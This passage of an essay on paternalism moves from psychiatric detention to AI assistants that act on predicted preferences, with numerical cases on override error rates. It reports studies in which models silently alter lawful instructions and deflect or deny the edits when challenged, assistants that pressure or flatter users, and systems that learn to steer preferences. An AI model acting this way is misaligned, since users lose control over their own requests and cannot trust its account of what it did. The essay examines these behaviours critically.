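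After three months, approval ranged from 46 per cent at the Swedish site to 86 per cent at the Italian one. Differences in diagnosis, symptoms and background did not explain the variation between countries. In England, patients who were more satisfied with their treatment in the first week were more likely to approve of their admission a year later. So the figures partly measure how well hospitals treat people after admission. If later approval justified an admission, a hospital could make its past detentions more justified by serving better food and treating patients more politely. But a patient whom it had no good reason to detain would still have a complaint.

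Doctors can also discount the answers they do not like. Patients with schizophrenia approved of their admission less often, and the European team suggested that this might reflect a lack of insight into their illness. That may be true of many of them, but if doctors treat approval as evidence of recovery and disapproval as evidence of continued illness, no answer could count against the admission. To avoid this, researchers would have to judge recovery separately from the patient's opinion of the hospital, for example by whether she can work, manage her money and describe her illness accurately. In England, patients who were functioning better at admission were less likely to find it justified, which suggests that some objections should be taken seriously.

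The studies also lack a comparison group, because they followed people whom hospitals detained but not similar people who refused care and went home. Some of those who went home might later say they wished somebody had stopped them, and others might say they were relieved to have been left alone. Without their answers, we cannot tell whether detained patients approve because the admission helped or because people tend to accept what has happened to them.

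### Asking in advance to be overruled

People who have been through such episodes can say in advance how they want to be treated in the next one. In a self-binding directive, a patient who is well describes the signs of a relapse and asks for treatment, including admission to hospital, even if she refuses it at the time.

Tania Gergel and colleagues surveyed people with bipolar disorder in Britain about self-binding directives and published the results in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2021. Of the 565 people who explained their views, 82 per cent were in favour, most of them because illness distorts their thinking. Twelve per cent were against, and some of these thought that their wishes when unwell were still valid. The respondents had volunteered for an online survey, and supporting the idea is easier than signing a directive that could lead to the police coming to their home. The result still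 shows that many people who have been both well and ill want the wishes they have when well to take priority.

A directive has an advantage over a policy based on what most patients later approve, because it applies only to the person who signed it. Somebody in the 12 per cent can decline to write one, but the policy would still apply to her. A directive can also be specific. A woman who knows her own illness might write that doctors should act once she has gone three nights without sleep and started giving away her savings, so that they don't have to judge whether her generosity is foolish. They must still find out whether she is in the state she described or has calmly changed her mind, and they may get this wrong. After each episode she can keep, amend or revoke the directive, so her view of one admission can affect whether she is admitted again.

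## Proposals for AI that acts on what people would want, 2004–2026

In a self-binding directive, a patient tells doctors what she has decided. Since 2004, some AI researchers have proposed systems that would instead act on modeled preferences, meaning the system's own predictions, inferred from data, of what a person wants or would want. Unlike the patients for whom bioethicists designed their predictors, the people these systems would serve can usually speak, and they may ask for something other than what the system predicts.

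### What humanity would want if it knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) asks what goal to give a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses wrongly and asks for box A. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B, since he would ask for B if he knew where the diamond was. A helper could tell Fred where it is, hand him box B, secretly move the diamond to box A, or let him learn from his mistake. Like the traveller at Mill's unsafe bridge, Fred has a fact wrong and would say so as soon as he learned the truth.

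The AI would go much further and predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and better, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred. If Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, his extrapolated volition does not include the murder.

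Yudkowsky wanted an AI to extrapolate the wishes of all humankind and act where they largely agreed. A strong and settled wish of 10 per cent of people might cancel a weak and confused wish of 60 per cent. He also classed extrapolated wishes by their distance from the person's present self. A person would readily agree to a near wish if somebody explained it, would accept a more distant one only after long education and argument, and could not understand the most distant at all. He thought distant wishes should count for more when they forbid something than when they demand it, though he added that the first version of the system might leave this rule out.

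Bosanquet's "real will" had the same structure, but he looked for it in a society's laws, whereas Yudkowsky's AI would use models of living people to calculate what they would want. Yudkowsky also denied that the result had any moral authority over someone who disagreed with it. He claimed that the scheme would keep humankind in charge of its own destiny. This is hard to accept, because on Enoch's account of sovereignty people have the last say only if their actual decisions count, and the AI's prediction could overrule those decisions. When a questioner worried about coercion, Yudkowsky conceded that the majority's extrapolated wishes might override a minority. He refused to include a bill of rights, because the programmers would then be deciding for everyone, but he considered appointing a "Last Judge" who could look at the predicted outcome and stop the project.

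Yudkowsky was much closer to Mill on how people should treat each other. He thought a helpful person should not act on a friend's extrapolated wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", so on this view the motorcyclist's friend must return her keys. Yudkowsky argued that people extrapolate unreliably and are too fond of running each other's lives. He thought that "different precautions apply" to a very powerful machine, and that it would not help Fred to give him a genie that would warn him about a fatal wish and then grant it. These reasons resemble Mill's argument from knowledge, and they would not apply to a sufficiently accurate and well-meaning machine. They do not address Mill's other argument, that a person's way of life is best because it is his own.

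### Why Yudkowsky stepped back

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later wiki page on the proposal, still presents it as the ideal goal for a superintelligence whose makers can give it any goal, however complicated. But it advises giving the first advanced AI a limited task instead, because an AI that pursues an open-ended mission on its own is harder to make safe, and because even applying a phrase like "know more" requires difficult value judgments. In MIRI's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky called the plan unworkable on a first try because what the AI would have to learn is "too weird and complicated". He thought building an AI that accepts human correction also looked unworkable, though less so.

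The wiki page proposes extrapolating what everyone now alive would want, including young children and people who have never heard of AI, arguing that it would be unfair to ignore them because they are powerless. It leaves out animals and the dead, reasoning that the living can include them later if, on reflection, they would want to. A commenter replied that others could argue just as well for counting future generations, or for weighting people by their present influence.

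How the AI combines these wishes also matters. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note about a flaw that Thomas Cederborg had found in one method, in which people's extrapolated selves bargain with each other and a randomly chosen person decides everything if the bargaining fails. Suppose 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for the rest, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For everybody else, failure is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, which is slightly worse than no future at all, so they would give the 1 per cent nearly anything to avoid it. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who might miss this flaw, possibly including himself, could not be relied on to build the system, and that the proposal "probably wasn't a good move" for unenhanced humans to attempt. He gave up the plan because people would probably get it wrong, and did not say that they would lack permission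 to carry it out.

### Inferring values from choices

A more modest method estimates what one person values from what she does. The system observes her choices, assumes a model of how she makes mistakes, and looks for the values that best explain what it has seen. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common model, on which the probability that she chooses an option *c* grows with its expected value to her, *U*(*c*):

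*P*(*c*) ∝ exp(*β* × *U*(*c*))

The number *β* measures how reliably she chooses the option she values most. At zero she chooses at random, and as *β* grows she comes closer to always choosing that option.

Suppose the rider leaves her helmet at home on eight mornings out of ten. With two options, the model implies that *β* times the difference in their value is the logarithm of 8/2, or about 1.39. If *β* is 1, riding bareheaded is worth 1.39 units more to her than wearing the helmet. If *β* is 0.5, it is worth 2.77 units more. If *β* is −1, she values the helmet more but tends to choose what she values less. All three values of *β* fit her behavior equally well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that even a preference for simple explanations does not rule out that people systematically act against their own values.

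A designer therefore has to decide what counts as a mistake before the system can learn what people want. VanDeVeer faced the same problem in separating what impairs a person's judgment from what belongs to her character. More data about the rider's mornings will not show whether her hurry distorts her choice or gives her a good reason for it. Real mistakes are also less random than those in the model. For example, people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains and may change their minds when somebody describes the same options differently.

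### When disobedience would serve the person better

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) used this kind of inference to ask when a robot should depart from an order. In their model, only the person knows what she values. At each step she orders an action, and the robot decides whether to carry it out. They compare a robot that always obeys with one that estimates her values from all her orders so far and does whatever is best by that estimate. They define the "autonomy advantage" as the extra value that the second robot obtains for her compared with the first.

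"Should Robots Be Obedient?" (2017) proved that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the person never makes a mistake. If she sometimes does, the robot can learn from her past orders what she generally cares about and use that to correct a bad one. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually help her by correcting them, but the longer it takes to learn what she cares about, because her orders are poorer evidence of it.

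A navigation system might choose between two roads for a rider each morning. From Monday to Saturday, the faster road saves her ten minutes, and she orders it four times in five. A system that has learned her values and always picks the faster road on those days saves her an average of two minutes a day compared with one that obeys her. On Sundays she orders the slow road because it runs along the sea, which makes it worth thirty minutes more to her than the fast one. If the system's model includes time and danger but not scenery, it will treat her order as a mistake and choose the fast road. Over a week she gains twelve minutes and loses the equivalent of thirty, so she would be better off with the system that obeys her.

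Milli and colleagues found the same effect in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features the person might care about. A robot whose model lacked some of these features disobeyed too often and could do worse than blind obedience. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot obey more often, because it had more ways to explain an odd order as something the person really wanted, and the robot still gained something for the person. They also devised a check for missing features, in which the robot obeys the first ten orders and tests whether its model can explain each one separately. If the model often cannot, the robot should go on obeying. They concluded that robots should eventually decide when to follow orders but should for now "err on the side of obedience".

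That advice is sensible, but the model treats an order only as evidence of which action is best. In Scanlon's terms, it captures the predictive value of choice and leaves out its other kinds of value. We could include the rider's wish to have her orders followed among the things she cares about. If she minds being overruled as much as losing twelve minutes, the system should never overrule her to save ten. But it would still overrule her to save fifteen, so it would be weighing her wish against her other preferences rather than giving her the final decision.

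### Preferences that the system changes

Milli and colleagues assumed that the person's values stay the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. When she then asks for fast food, her prior consent conflicts with her present wish. In another version, the assistant has learned in training that users are more satisfied if it soothes their worries about health than if it keeps encouraging good habits. It therefore soothes Alice's worries, and she ends up eating badly and approving of what it did.

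AI researchers usually represent what a person wants with a reward function, which gives each action a score. Carroll and colleagues let this function depend on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. The same action may then have several scores, and the designer must choose which one to use.

Suppose an assistant fills a woman's evenings for two months with either novels or short video clips. At first, a month of novels is worth 6 to her and a month of clips is worth 4. After a month of clips, her tastes change permanently, so that a month of clips is worth 9 and a month of novels is worth 2.

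| Plan | Judged by her original tastes | Judged by her tastes at the time | Judged by her final tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novels in both months | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Clips in both months | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 9 + 9 = 18 |

Mixed plans are never best. An assistant that maximises her satisfaction at the time will choose clips, even though she prefers novels at first. The case for clips is even stronger for an assistant that maximises her final approval. If they planned only one month ahead, the first would choose novels (6 against 4 by her tastes at the time), but the second would still choose clips (9 against 6 by her tastes at the end). Carroll and colleagues likewise find that short planning horizons remove some incentives to influence people but not others. A short horizon can even make matters worse, because a system that optimises only for the next click has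 no incentive to avoid clickbait that later destroys the user's trust.

They argue that recommender systems trained on clicks roughly follow the user's tastes at the time, while chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers come closer to the final standard. A chatbot trained this way may learn to flatter users or hide information from them if that earns a better rating. Unlike Chwang's mad scientist, who deliberately produced his victims' consent, a system can learn to produce approval without any designer intending it.

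Judging by a person's original tastes does not solve the problem. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but hates it once he becomes one. An assistant that follows his original ambition will make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he becomes. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find faults in each. They place coherent extrapolated volition among the standards based on a single correct set of values, and object that somebody must still choose that set.

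Carroll and colleagues' most cautious standard permits a plan only if it is at least as good as doing nothing from the standpoint of every state of mind the person could come to have. If the woman would read novels without the assistant, the standard rules out the clips because they are worse by her original tastes. But this gives each possible self the kind of veto that Scanlon disliked in Gaus's theory, and in several of their examples only doing nothing passes. The standard would also rule out some good influences. If we swap "novels" and "clips" in the example, the same numbers describe a teenager who prefers clips until a month of novels teaches her to love reading. Most of us would want a teacher to bring that about. Carroll and colleagues recognise that we may not be able to tell from the numbers alone which kind of influence is acceptable.

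Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think this standard is too conservative, because people's preferences always develop through their dealings with the world, including their tools. They would let a system influence people within limits. It should not set a person's immediate wants against her deeper values, make her factual beliefs less accurate, or close off her options when it is unsure what she wants. She should also endorse the result under the preferences she ends up with, and the system may change her preferences only by a limited amount and at a limited speed.

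The requirement of endorsement does not protect the woman from the assistant, because she now loves clips and endorses them. The cap on influence might protect her, but a cap tight enough to rule out the clips could also rule out the teacher, since both change a person's tastes by the same amount. Kanwal and Tran partly answer this by letting the baseline vary, so that designers could compare an educational system with a human tutor instead of with no intervention. They leave the limits and the baseline for others to settle, and doing so will require distinguishing teaching from manipulation, a distinction Chwang left "nebulous".

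### Choices that change the chooser

Some choices would change a person's values even if no system influenced her. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) discusses the decision to become a parent, drawing on the philosopher L. A. Paul. Someone without children cannot fully know what it would be like to have them, and having them may change what she cares about. An AI might try to predict how much she would value parenthood from her messages, her diary and how often she watches videos of babies. But to base a prediction on the videos, it needs a generalisation about how much people who watch them come to value parenthood. Villiger concludes that her data only places her in a narrower group of similar people, and that the values in the prediction are not her own. The bioethicist Ben Schwan had suggested that a personalised predictor might help to justify overruling a competent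 patient whose decision conflicts with her deeper commitments. Villiger points out that this implies the predictor could know the patient's values better than she does, and does not think it could in a choice like parenthood.

A generalisation can be good evidence about an individual, and her sister would also rely on what she knows about other people, so the objection that the values are not her own is too strong as it stands. But Villiger also argues that even a perfect prediction would not settle what she ought to do. If it showed that she would be glad to be a parent afterwards but does not want to be one now, she would still have to decide how much weight to give her later preferences.

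With other choices, there may be no preference to predict until the person decides. Villiger describes someone choosing between becoming a doctor and a philosopher. Neither career is better for her, but she is not indifferent between them. On Ruth Chang's view, she can commit to one and so give herself a new reason to prefer it. If she commits to medicine, an AI that studies her afterwards will see the same behavior as if she had preferred it all along. If the AI acts before she decides, on a prediction that she prefers medicine, it takes from her the decision that would have made the prediction true.

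### Norms that people could agree on

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than target preferences. In their view, everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate and agree on them. Different systems would follow different standards, and designers would no longer need to combine everyone's preferences into one goal for a single powerful AI.

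We would then ask what rule riders, other road users and manufacturers could accept for the rider's navigation system. They might agree that it must warn her about ice on the road she has chosen but may not reroute her without asking. The system could follow this rule without knowing that she loves the sea. The rule would still apply if the system changed her tastes, although the parties might want another rule about such changes.

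Real negotiations among millions of people are slow and expensive. In 2025 Sydney Levine and colleagues proposed "resource-rational contractualism", in which an AI approximates the agreement people would reach and works harder at this when accuracy matters more. It might apply a familiar rule in ordinary cases and simulate a negotiation only when the stakes are high and no rule fits.

A simulated agreement is a hypothetical one, so Ronald Dworkin's objection applies to it. The manufacturer cannot hold the rider to a bargain that was simulated using models of her and other people. Scanlon avoided this objection by asking what people could reasonably reject, but a simulation of bargaining shows what they would accept. People accept bad terms when they are ignorant or have no better alternative, and Cederborg's example shows how much a bargain can depend on what happens if it fails. The designers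 could instruct the simulated parties to reject rules only for good reasons. The system would then need its own standard for which reasons are good, and those reasons could justify the rule without the agreement, as with other appeals to what rational people would accept.

A simulation may still be useful as evidence. It might raise an objection the designers had overlooked, such as that of the driver whose burn scars make a seat belt painful, and they could then ask real people in his position. It is least likely to help people whose reasons are rare, because there is little data to model them with. Simpler approximations have the same weakness. A rule of thumb that matches the ideal agreement in 99 cases out of 100 may fail in the one where somebody has the strongest complaint, and contractualism gives that complaint more weight than the average result. Developers should therefore test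 such a system on the people its rules burden most, as well as on how often it gets the answer right.

The actual negotiation that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want would have a stronger claim to bind the rider than a simulated one, especially if riders took part. But as one participant among millions, she would not have the final decision about her own journey. If the negotiators let the system overrule her for her own good, they would still have to justify that to her.

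## Whether AI assistants may override their users, 2025–2026

The rider's navigation system can do little more than choose a road, but other AI agents now send email and make purchases through accounts their users have connected. They can carry out an order within seconds, including one the user will regret. Suppose a woman comes home furious at eleven at night, dictates an email telling her manager what she thinks of him, and orders her assistant to send it. From her past messages, the assistant predicts that by breakfast she will regret sending it. This modeled preference conflicts with what she has just said.

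### Warning, asking again, delaying, refusing and disobeying

The assistant could warn the user that her manager will decide on her promotion next week. Nobody needs her consent to tell her this, and Mill thought people should be free to advise and persuade one another. But the warning must be accurate, because exaggeration would distort her choice.

Asking her once whether she wants to send the email tonight is just as harmless. Asking repeatedly pressures her and may not help her decide. Harari (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, re-examined a randomized trial that compared a career-planning agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a written survey covering the same program. People who used the agent ended up less committed to their career plans and more doubtful. Harari coded all 17,930 conversation turns and linked the worse result to the agent's demands for a decision. The survey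 presented each decision once, while the agent asked again when people hesitated, and the people it pressed most ended up the most doubtful. Some of them may have hesitated because they already had doubts, so the pressure may not explain the whole difference.

Asking the woman for her reasons would be more useful than repeating the question. *Why This and Not That?* (2026), a study of decision-support conversations, warns that an assistant that always defers may reinforce a user's blind spots, while one that pursues its own objectives may ignore how users differ. It proposes that the assistant ask for the user's reasons at points where it would normally interpret her behavior silently. The woman might reply that she accepted another job this afternoon, which the assistant could not have learned from her old messages.

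If the assistant holds a user's email to her manager until morning, it takes away her control over when to send it. How much she loses depends on whether she knows about the delay and can get around it. She loses only some help if she can send the draft herself, but if she goes to bed believing that her manager has the email, she can no longer choose to send it that night. A delay that she cannot cancel therefore needs her consent or another strong reason.

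An assistant can usually refuse to help a user without her consent, just as the rider's friend can refuse to ride with her. If it doesn't send an email she asked it to send, it must tell her, so that she can send it some other way. Refusing halfway through a task may do more harm than refusing at the start, as when an agent books a flight out and then declines to book the flight home. If the assistant has the only copy of the user's draft or controls her password, refusing comes close to keeping the rider's keys.

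Finally, the assistant could act against her instruction by sending a politer email in her name or deleting the draft. It needs her consent to do either, because she gave it access to her account for other purposes. Mill's exception for the unsafe bridge will rarely apply, because an assistant already exchanging messages with its user has time to warn her. The exception might apply to an agent that discovers a danger while its user is asleep. Even then, it should normally pause the task, since a pause is easier to undo than a decision made in the user's place.

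Some models already change what users ask for without telling them. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 lawful and clear business instructions, such as drafting payment terms the parties had negotiated or writing a personnel policy, and counted how often each model silently weakened or altered what the user asked for. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8 per cent of cases and its Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7 per cent, against an average of 5.8 per cent for the other 13 models. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude overrides over four turns, the model explicitly admitted in 75.4 per cent of them that it had substituted its own judgment. In another 20 per cent it deflected, denied the edit or kept its caveats.

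Some of these overrides may not be paternalistic, because a model that softens a harsh personnel policy may protect the employees rather than the manager who ordered it. But a manager who doesn't notice the change cannot object to it, and he may issue the policy believing it contains what he asked for. If the model had refused, he could at least have written the policy himself.

### What the companies tell their models

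OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. OpenAI wants them to serve what people value, and to treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of it. "Ordinarily" implies that other evidence may sometimes be clearer. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what the user intends.

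OpenAI limits how far a model may act on preferences it infers from context. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes its warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency and risks paternalism. In OpenAI's example, a user wants to send an angry email. The model may consider that she might regret it and may help her reflect, but must not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". Berlin objected to the same step when he attacked theories of the real will. Under OpenAI's rule, the assistant may warn her and ask a question, but should then send the email.

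Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples teach little about difficult cases, because several considerations already settle the answer. The angry email is one of the easier examples, since the woman can apologise in the morning. The passage is less useful for an order that nobody can undo.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models comes closer to a test of hypothetical consent. It treats a user's reliance on the model as acceptable if she would endorse that reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, while a student who wants to become a programmer may not. The test helps a model decide how to help and whether to encourage dependence, but it does not imply that the model may disobey an order the user would withdraw on reflection. In Enoch's terms, reflective endorsement concerns nonalienation, but the user's order also involves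 her sovereignty. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. A model that relies on character is freer to respond well to an unusual case, but its user can less easily predict what it will do.

In September 2026, Microsoft released a draft code of conduct to guide the models it develops from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The education magazine THE Journal reported that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. The draft also requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. An assistant that followed it would have to stop openly instead of quietly rewriting the woman's email. But "human control" may mean control by an employer or by Microsoft, and a model entirely under a company's control can still overrule the person using it.

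The same question arises at OpenAI, which puts users last in what it calls the chain of command. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. If a shop builds an assistant on an OpenAI model, some of the assistant's apparent concern for the customer may come from the shop's instructions.

A published rule also does not guarantee the behavior it describes. Harari found that the career agent followed instructions that were easy to check, such as a limit on reply length. Its developers had also told it not to flatter people and to challenge them gently, yet it praised them in half of its turns and almost never challenged them. GPT-4o is an old model, but the problem persists. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol a few weeks after revising the Model Spec, and AlShikh found that the model silently altered 12.4 per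 cent of his instructions.

### What users accept

In a field study for *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, Mihale-Wilson (2025) asked 305 people about 23 everyday situations in which an assistant took more or less initiative. They broadly accepted what the study calls soft paternalism, but consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own, even in some cases where they did not think this reduced their autonomy. Perhaps they disliked losing the last say, although they would have been content with the result, much as Enoch dislikes his daughter's control of the salt. They may also simply have distrusted the technology. Either way, general approval of helpful interference does not give an assistant consent to any particular act, and the people who accept it cannot consent for those who don't.

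*HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests six ways in which an AI assistant might support a person's control over her life. A language model wrote 500 simulated requests for each, 3,000 in all. Another model scored the replies of 20 assistants, and 468 people rated a subset for comparison. Support was low to moderate overall. Anthropic's models scored best on average but worst at avoiding "value manipulation". In the tests for this, a user states a very unusual value, such as a preference for palindromic numbers, and must choose between satisfying it and gaining something conventional, like money. A model loses points if it steers her towards the conventional option.

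These models are now out of date, but the test identifies the people for whom modeled preferences are most likely to be wrong. The rider who loves the wind on her scalp has an unusual value too, and an assistant that corrects it may be replacing it with what most other riders prefer. VanDeVeer's objection to a generic rational chooser applies to that assistant even if its developers call it personalized.

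Another part of the benchmark rewards what looks like mild paternalism. A user asks the assistant to make a major life decision for her, explains that the stress of deciding is making her ill, and promises to act on the answer. The assistant scores well if it declines. Sturgeon and colleagues argue that she should remain the source of her own actions and that the model knows too little about her to decide well. Both are good reasons for caution, but she has consented to let the assistant decide. It can refuse without wronging her, since it takes nothing from her, though it can hardly claim to be carrying out her wishes.

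Assistants can also do harm by agreeing too readily. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai for signs that they might distort a user's view of reality, lead her to value judgments that were not really her own, or prompt her to act against her values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were considerably more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users had the model write entire personal messages that involved value judgments and apparently sent them word for word.

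Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more of this potential for disempowerment. Ratings reflect what users think at the time, and Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm rather than what later happened to users. Still, the finding makes it risky for a company to use ratings as evidence that users would approve of an intervention on reflection. An assistant that praises the woman's furious email may please her more than one that mentions the promotion, and may please her again the next day by agreeing that the manager deserved it.

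### How often an override would be mistaken

Asking permission for everything would make an agent tiresome to use, so some researchers want to predict users' answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people whether they would let an assistant share their data with another tool in various imaginary situations. They used the answers to build a system that predicts whether a user would allow a given item to be shared. Its predictions were right 85.1 per cent of the time overall, and 94.4 per cent of the time when limited to high-confidence predictions. Without any history of the user's own decisions, its accuracy was 66.9 per cent.

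Of the system's positive predictions, 92.8 per cent were correct (its precision), and it found 85.2 per cent of the actual positives (its recall). If all these figures describe the same set of decisions, about 70 per cent of the decisions were positive, and the system classified about 85 per cent of both the positive and the negative decisions correctly. In that case, without the user's history it did no better than always giving the more common answer. Participants often allowed too much or too little, so a correct prediction may reproduce a decision that served the user badly.

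Wu and colleagues designed the system for cases in which the user has said nothing about the item, so a wrong guess may expose her data but contradicts no instruction. An assistant that overrides an instruction must instead predict that the user will disown what she has just said. Suppose that users give 1,000 instructions and would disown 20 of them on reflection. A detector that is right 85 per cent of the time on both kinds of instruction would flag 17 of the 20, but also 15 per cent of the other 980, or 147. If the assistant overrode every flagged instruction, 147 of its 164 overrides would be mistaken, or about nine in ten.

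The result depends on how rare regretted instructions are as well as on the accuracy of the detector:

| Share of instructions users would disown | Accuracy on both kinds | Correct flags per 1,000 | Mistaken flags per 1,000 | Share of flags mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 17 | 147 | 90% |
| 2% | 95% | 19 | 49 | 72% |
| 2% | 99% | 20 | 10 | 33% |
| 20% | 85% | 170 | 120 | 41% |

At a rate of 2 per cent, the detector has to be right more than 98 per cent of the time for most of its flags to be correct. A company might do better by using the detector only on orders that people often regret, as in the last row. Even then, two overrides in five would frustrate someone who meant what she said.

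Using the same flags for warnings would make mistakes much less harmful. If each of the 147 people who meant their instruction spends ten seconds confirming it, they lose about 25 minutes in total, and the other 17 get a chance to reconsider. The assistant also learns more from their answers than from its own prediction. However, people who learn that nine warnings in ten are needless may stop reading them, so the assistant should save its warnings for orders that could do serious damage.

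Even a perfect detector would not give the assistant permission to override its users. It would flag all 20 regretted instructions and no others, but the 20 people who gave them would still get something other than what they asked for.

### Savings at two in the morning

At two in the morning, Daniel, who is 58, orders his AI assistant to send all his savings, $60,000, to his brother, whose restaurant is about to close. The bank cannot recall the payment once it goes out. The assistant tells him this and asks whether he would rather wait until nine, and he says no. May the assistant hold the money until nine anyway?

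The answer is easiest if Daniel gave prior consent. When he connected his bank account, he might have told the assistant to hold any payment above $5,000 that he ordered after eleven at night, even if he later insisted on sending it. He would have chosen the restriction for just this situation, and it would last only seven hours, unlike a lifetime ban from casinos. His refusal tonight still counts for something, because he may have reconsidered calmly. But it concerns his property rather than his body, so Sun's strongest reason for letting a present refusal prevail does not apply. Consent through a general clause in the terms of service would be much weaker, since Daniel probably clicked "Agree" without reading it.

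Suppose instead that the assistant relies on expected approval, because nine in ten people in Daniel's position later say they were glad of the delay. He may be the tenth, and he has already refused. It is also unclear when to ask him. Kanwal and Tran, who want people to endorse a system's influence afterwards, acknowledge that the answer depends on when they are asked. At nine in the morning, Daniel may be relieved that he still has his savings. A year later, he may blame the delay for the loss of the restaurant, or be thankful for it because the restaurant closed anyway. His approval would then depend more on what happened to the restaurant than on whether the assistant had any right to hold his money.

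Enoch's two values, nonalienation and sovereignty, help to explain what Daniel stands to lose. If Daniel has spent his life putting his family first, the gift may express one of his deepest commitments, and refusing to send it would go against both values. If he has promised the same money to his daughter for her education, the transfer may betray a commitment that matters more to him. The assistant could then say that waiting protects what he cares about, but waiting would still infringe his sovereignty over the timing. The assistant has a stronger justification for pausing if the account number differs from the one Daniel used for his brother last month. Daniel never decided to pay a stranger, so stopping to check the number respects the decision he made.

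Scanlon proposed his four conditions for laws, but we can also apply them to a rule that an assistant follows. Losing all his savings would harm Daniel very seriously. His choice protects him less well than usual because he is tired and perhaps frightened for his brother. Delaying the gift until morning takes away little of the choice's demonstrative value, whereas refusing to send the money at all would take away a good deal. The last condition is that the tendency to choose badly is widely shared. A rule that delays every large payment at night meets this condition, because anyone may decide badly when exhausted, but a rule that applied only to people whose data marked them as impulsive would not. Under the second rule, Daniel could reasonably resent learning that the assistant had delayed his payment and not his neighbour's. So although personal prediction helps an assistant to find people's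 individual values, it makes it harder to restrict them without insult.

### For and against the wait

The best argument for holding the payment is that it can't be reversed, and this argument requires no prediction about Daniel in particular. Suppose that 1,000 users order such transfers and that 100 of them would cancel by morning. If everybody waits, those 100 keep $6 million in total. Suppose also that nine of the others each lose $10,000 because their money arrives late, or $90,000 in all. Before knowing which group she will be in, each user can expect to keep $6,000 that she would rather not have sent, in exchange for an expected loss of $90 and a seven-hour delay. Nine in ten of these delays are unnecessary too, but they only postpone the user's decision by a night, whereas a mistaken override takes it away from her. Feinberg would also allow a pause to find out whether the choice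 is voluntary. Asking Daniel at two in the morning may not settle this, because his answer may come from the same exhaustion as the order.

One of the nine may see the figures differently. She could be a woman who is leaving a violent husband and has to move her savings before he wakes. If the transfer is delayed, she could lose the money and perhaps her safety, so she has the strongest complaint of anyone the rule affects. She may be unable to explain herself while he is in the next room, or unwilling to tell a company why she is leaving. An exception for emergencies would help her if she only had to claim it. But a fraudster on the telephone could coach his victim to claim it too, and the rule would then fail some of the people it was designed to protect.

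A waiting period is easiest to defend as a default that the company explains when a user connects her bank account, and that she can turn off then or later in the day. She should also be able to pay directly through her bank at any hour. The woman who is planning to leave could turn the waiting period off in advance, and Daniel could keep it as a precaution against himself. If the company has made no such arrangement and there are no signs of fraud or serious impairment, the assistant should send Daniel's money after the warning and the question, because he should not first learn that night that it can block his payments.

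### The company behind the assistant

The rider's friend gains nothing by keeping her keys, but the company that runs an assistant may gain from holding a payment or from letting it through. OpenAI's *Model Spec* of 27 October 2025 listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among OpenAI's aims. That is an ordinary aim for a business, but a company that fears being blamed for Daniel's ruin has a reason to stop him that is unrelated to his values. A company that takes a commission on purchases has a reason to carry out a foolish order quickly. One way to check a company's motives is to see whether it imposes the same wait on large payments to itself.

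An AI assistant can also repeat a mistake far more often than a friend can. A friend who misjudges the rider makes one mistake, and her other friends may judge her differently. If the detector in the constructed case examined ten million instructions a day, it would wrongly flag 1.47 million of them. It would also wrongly flag the same people repeatedly, since a model that misreads someone's unusual values today will probably misread them tomorrow. If several assistants run on the same model, that person cannot avoid its mistakes by switching assistants, and a refusal that would be harmless from one friend starts to have the effect of a prohibition.

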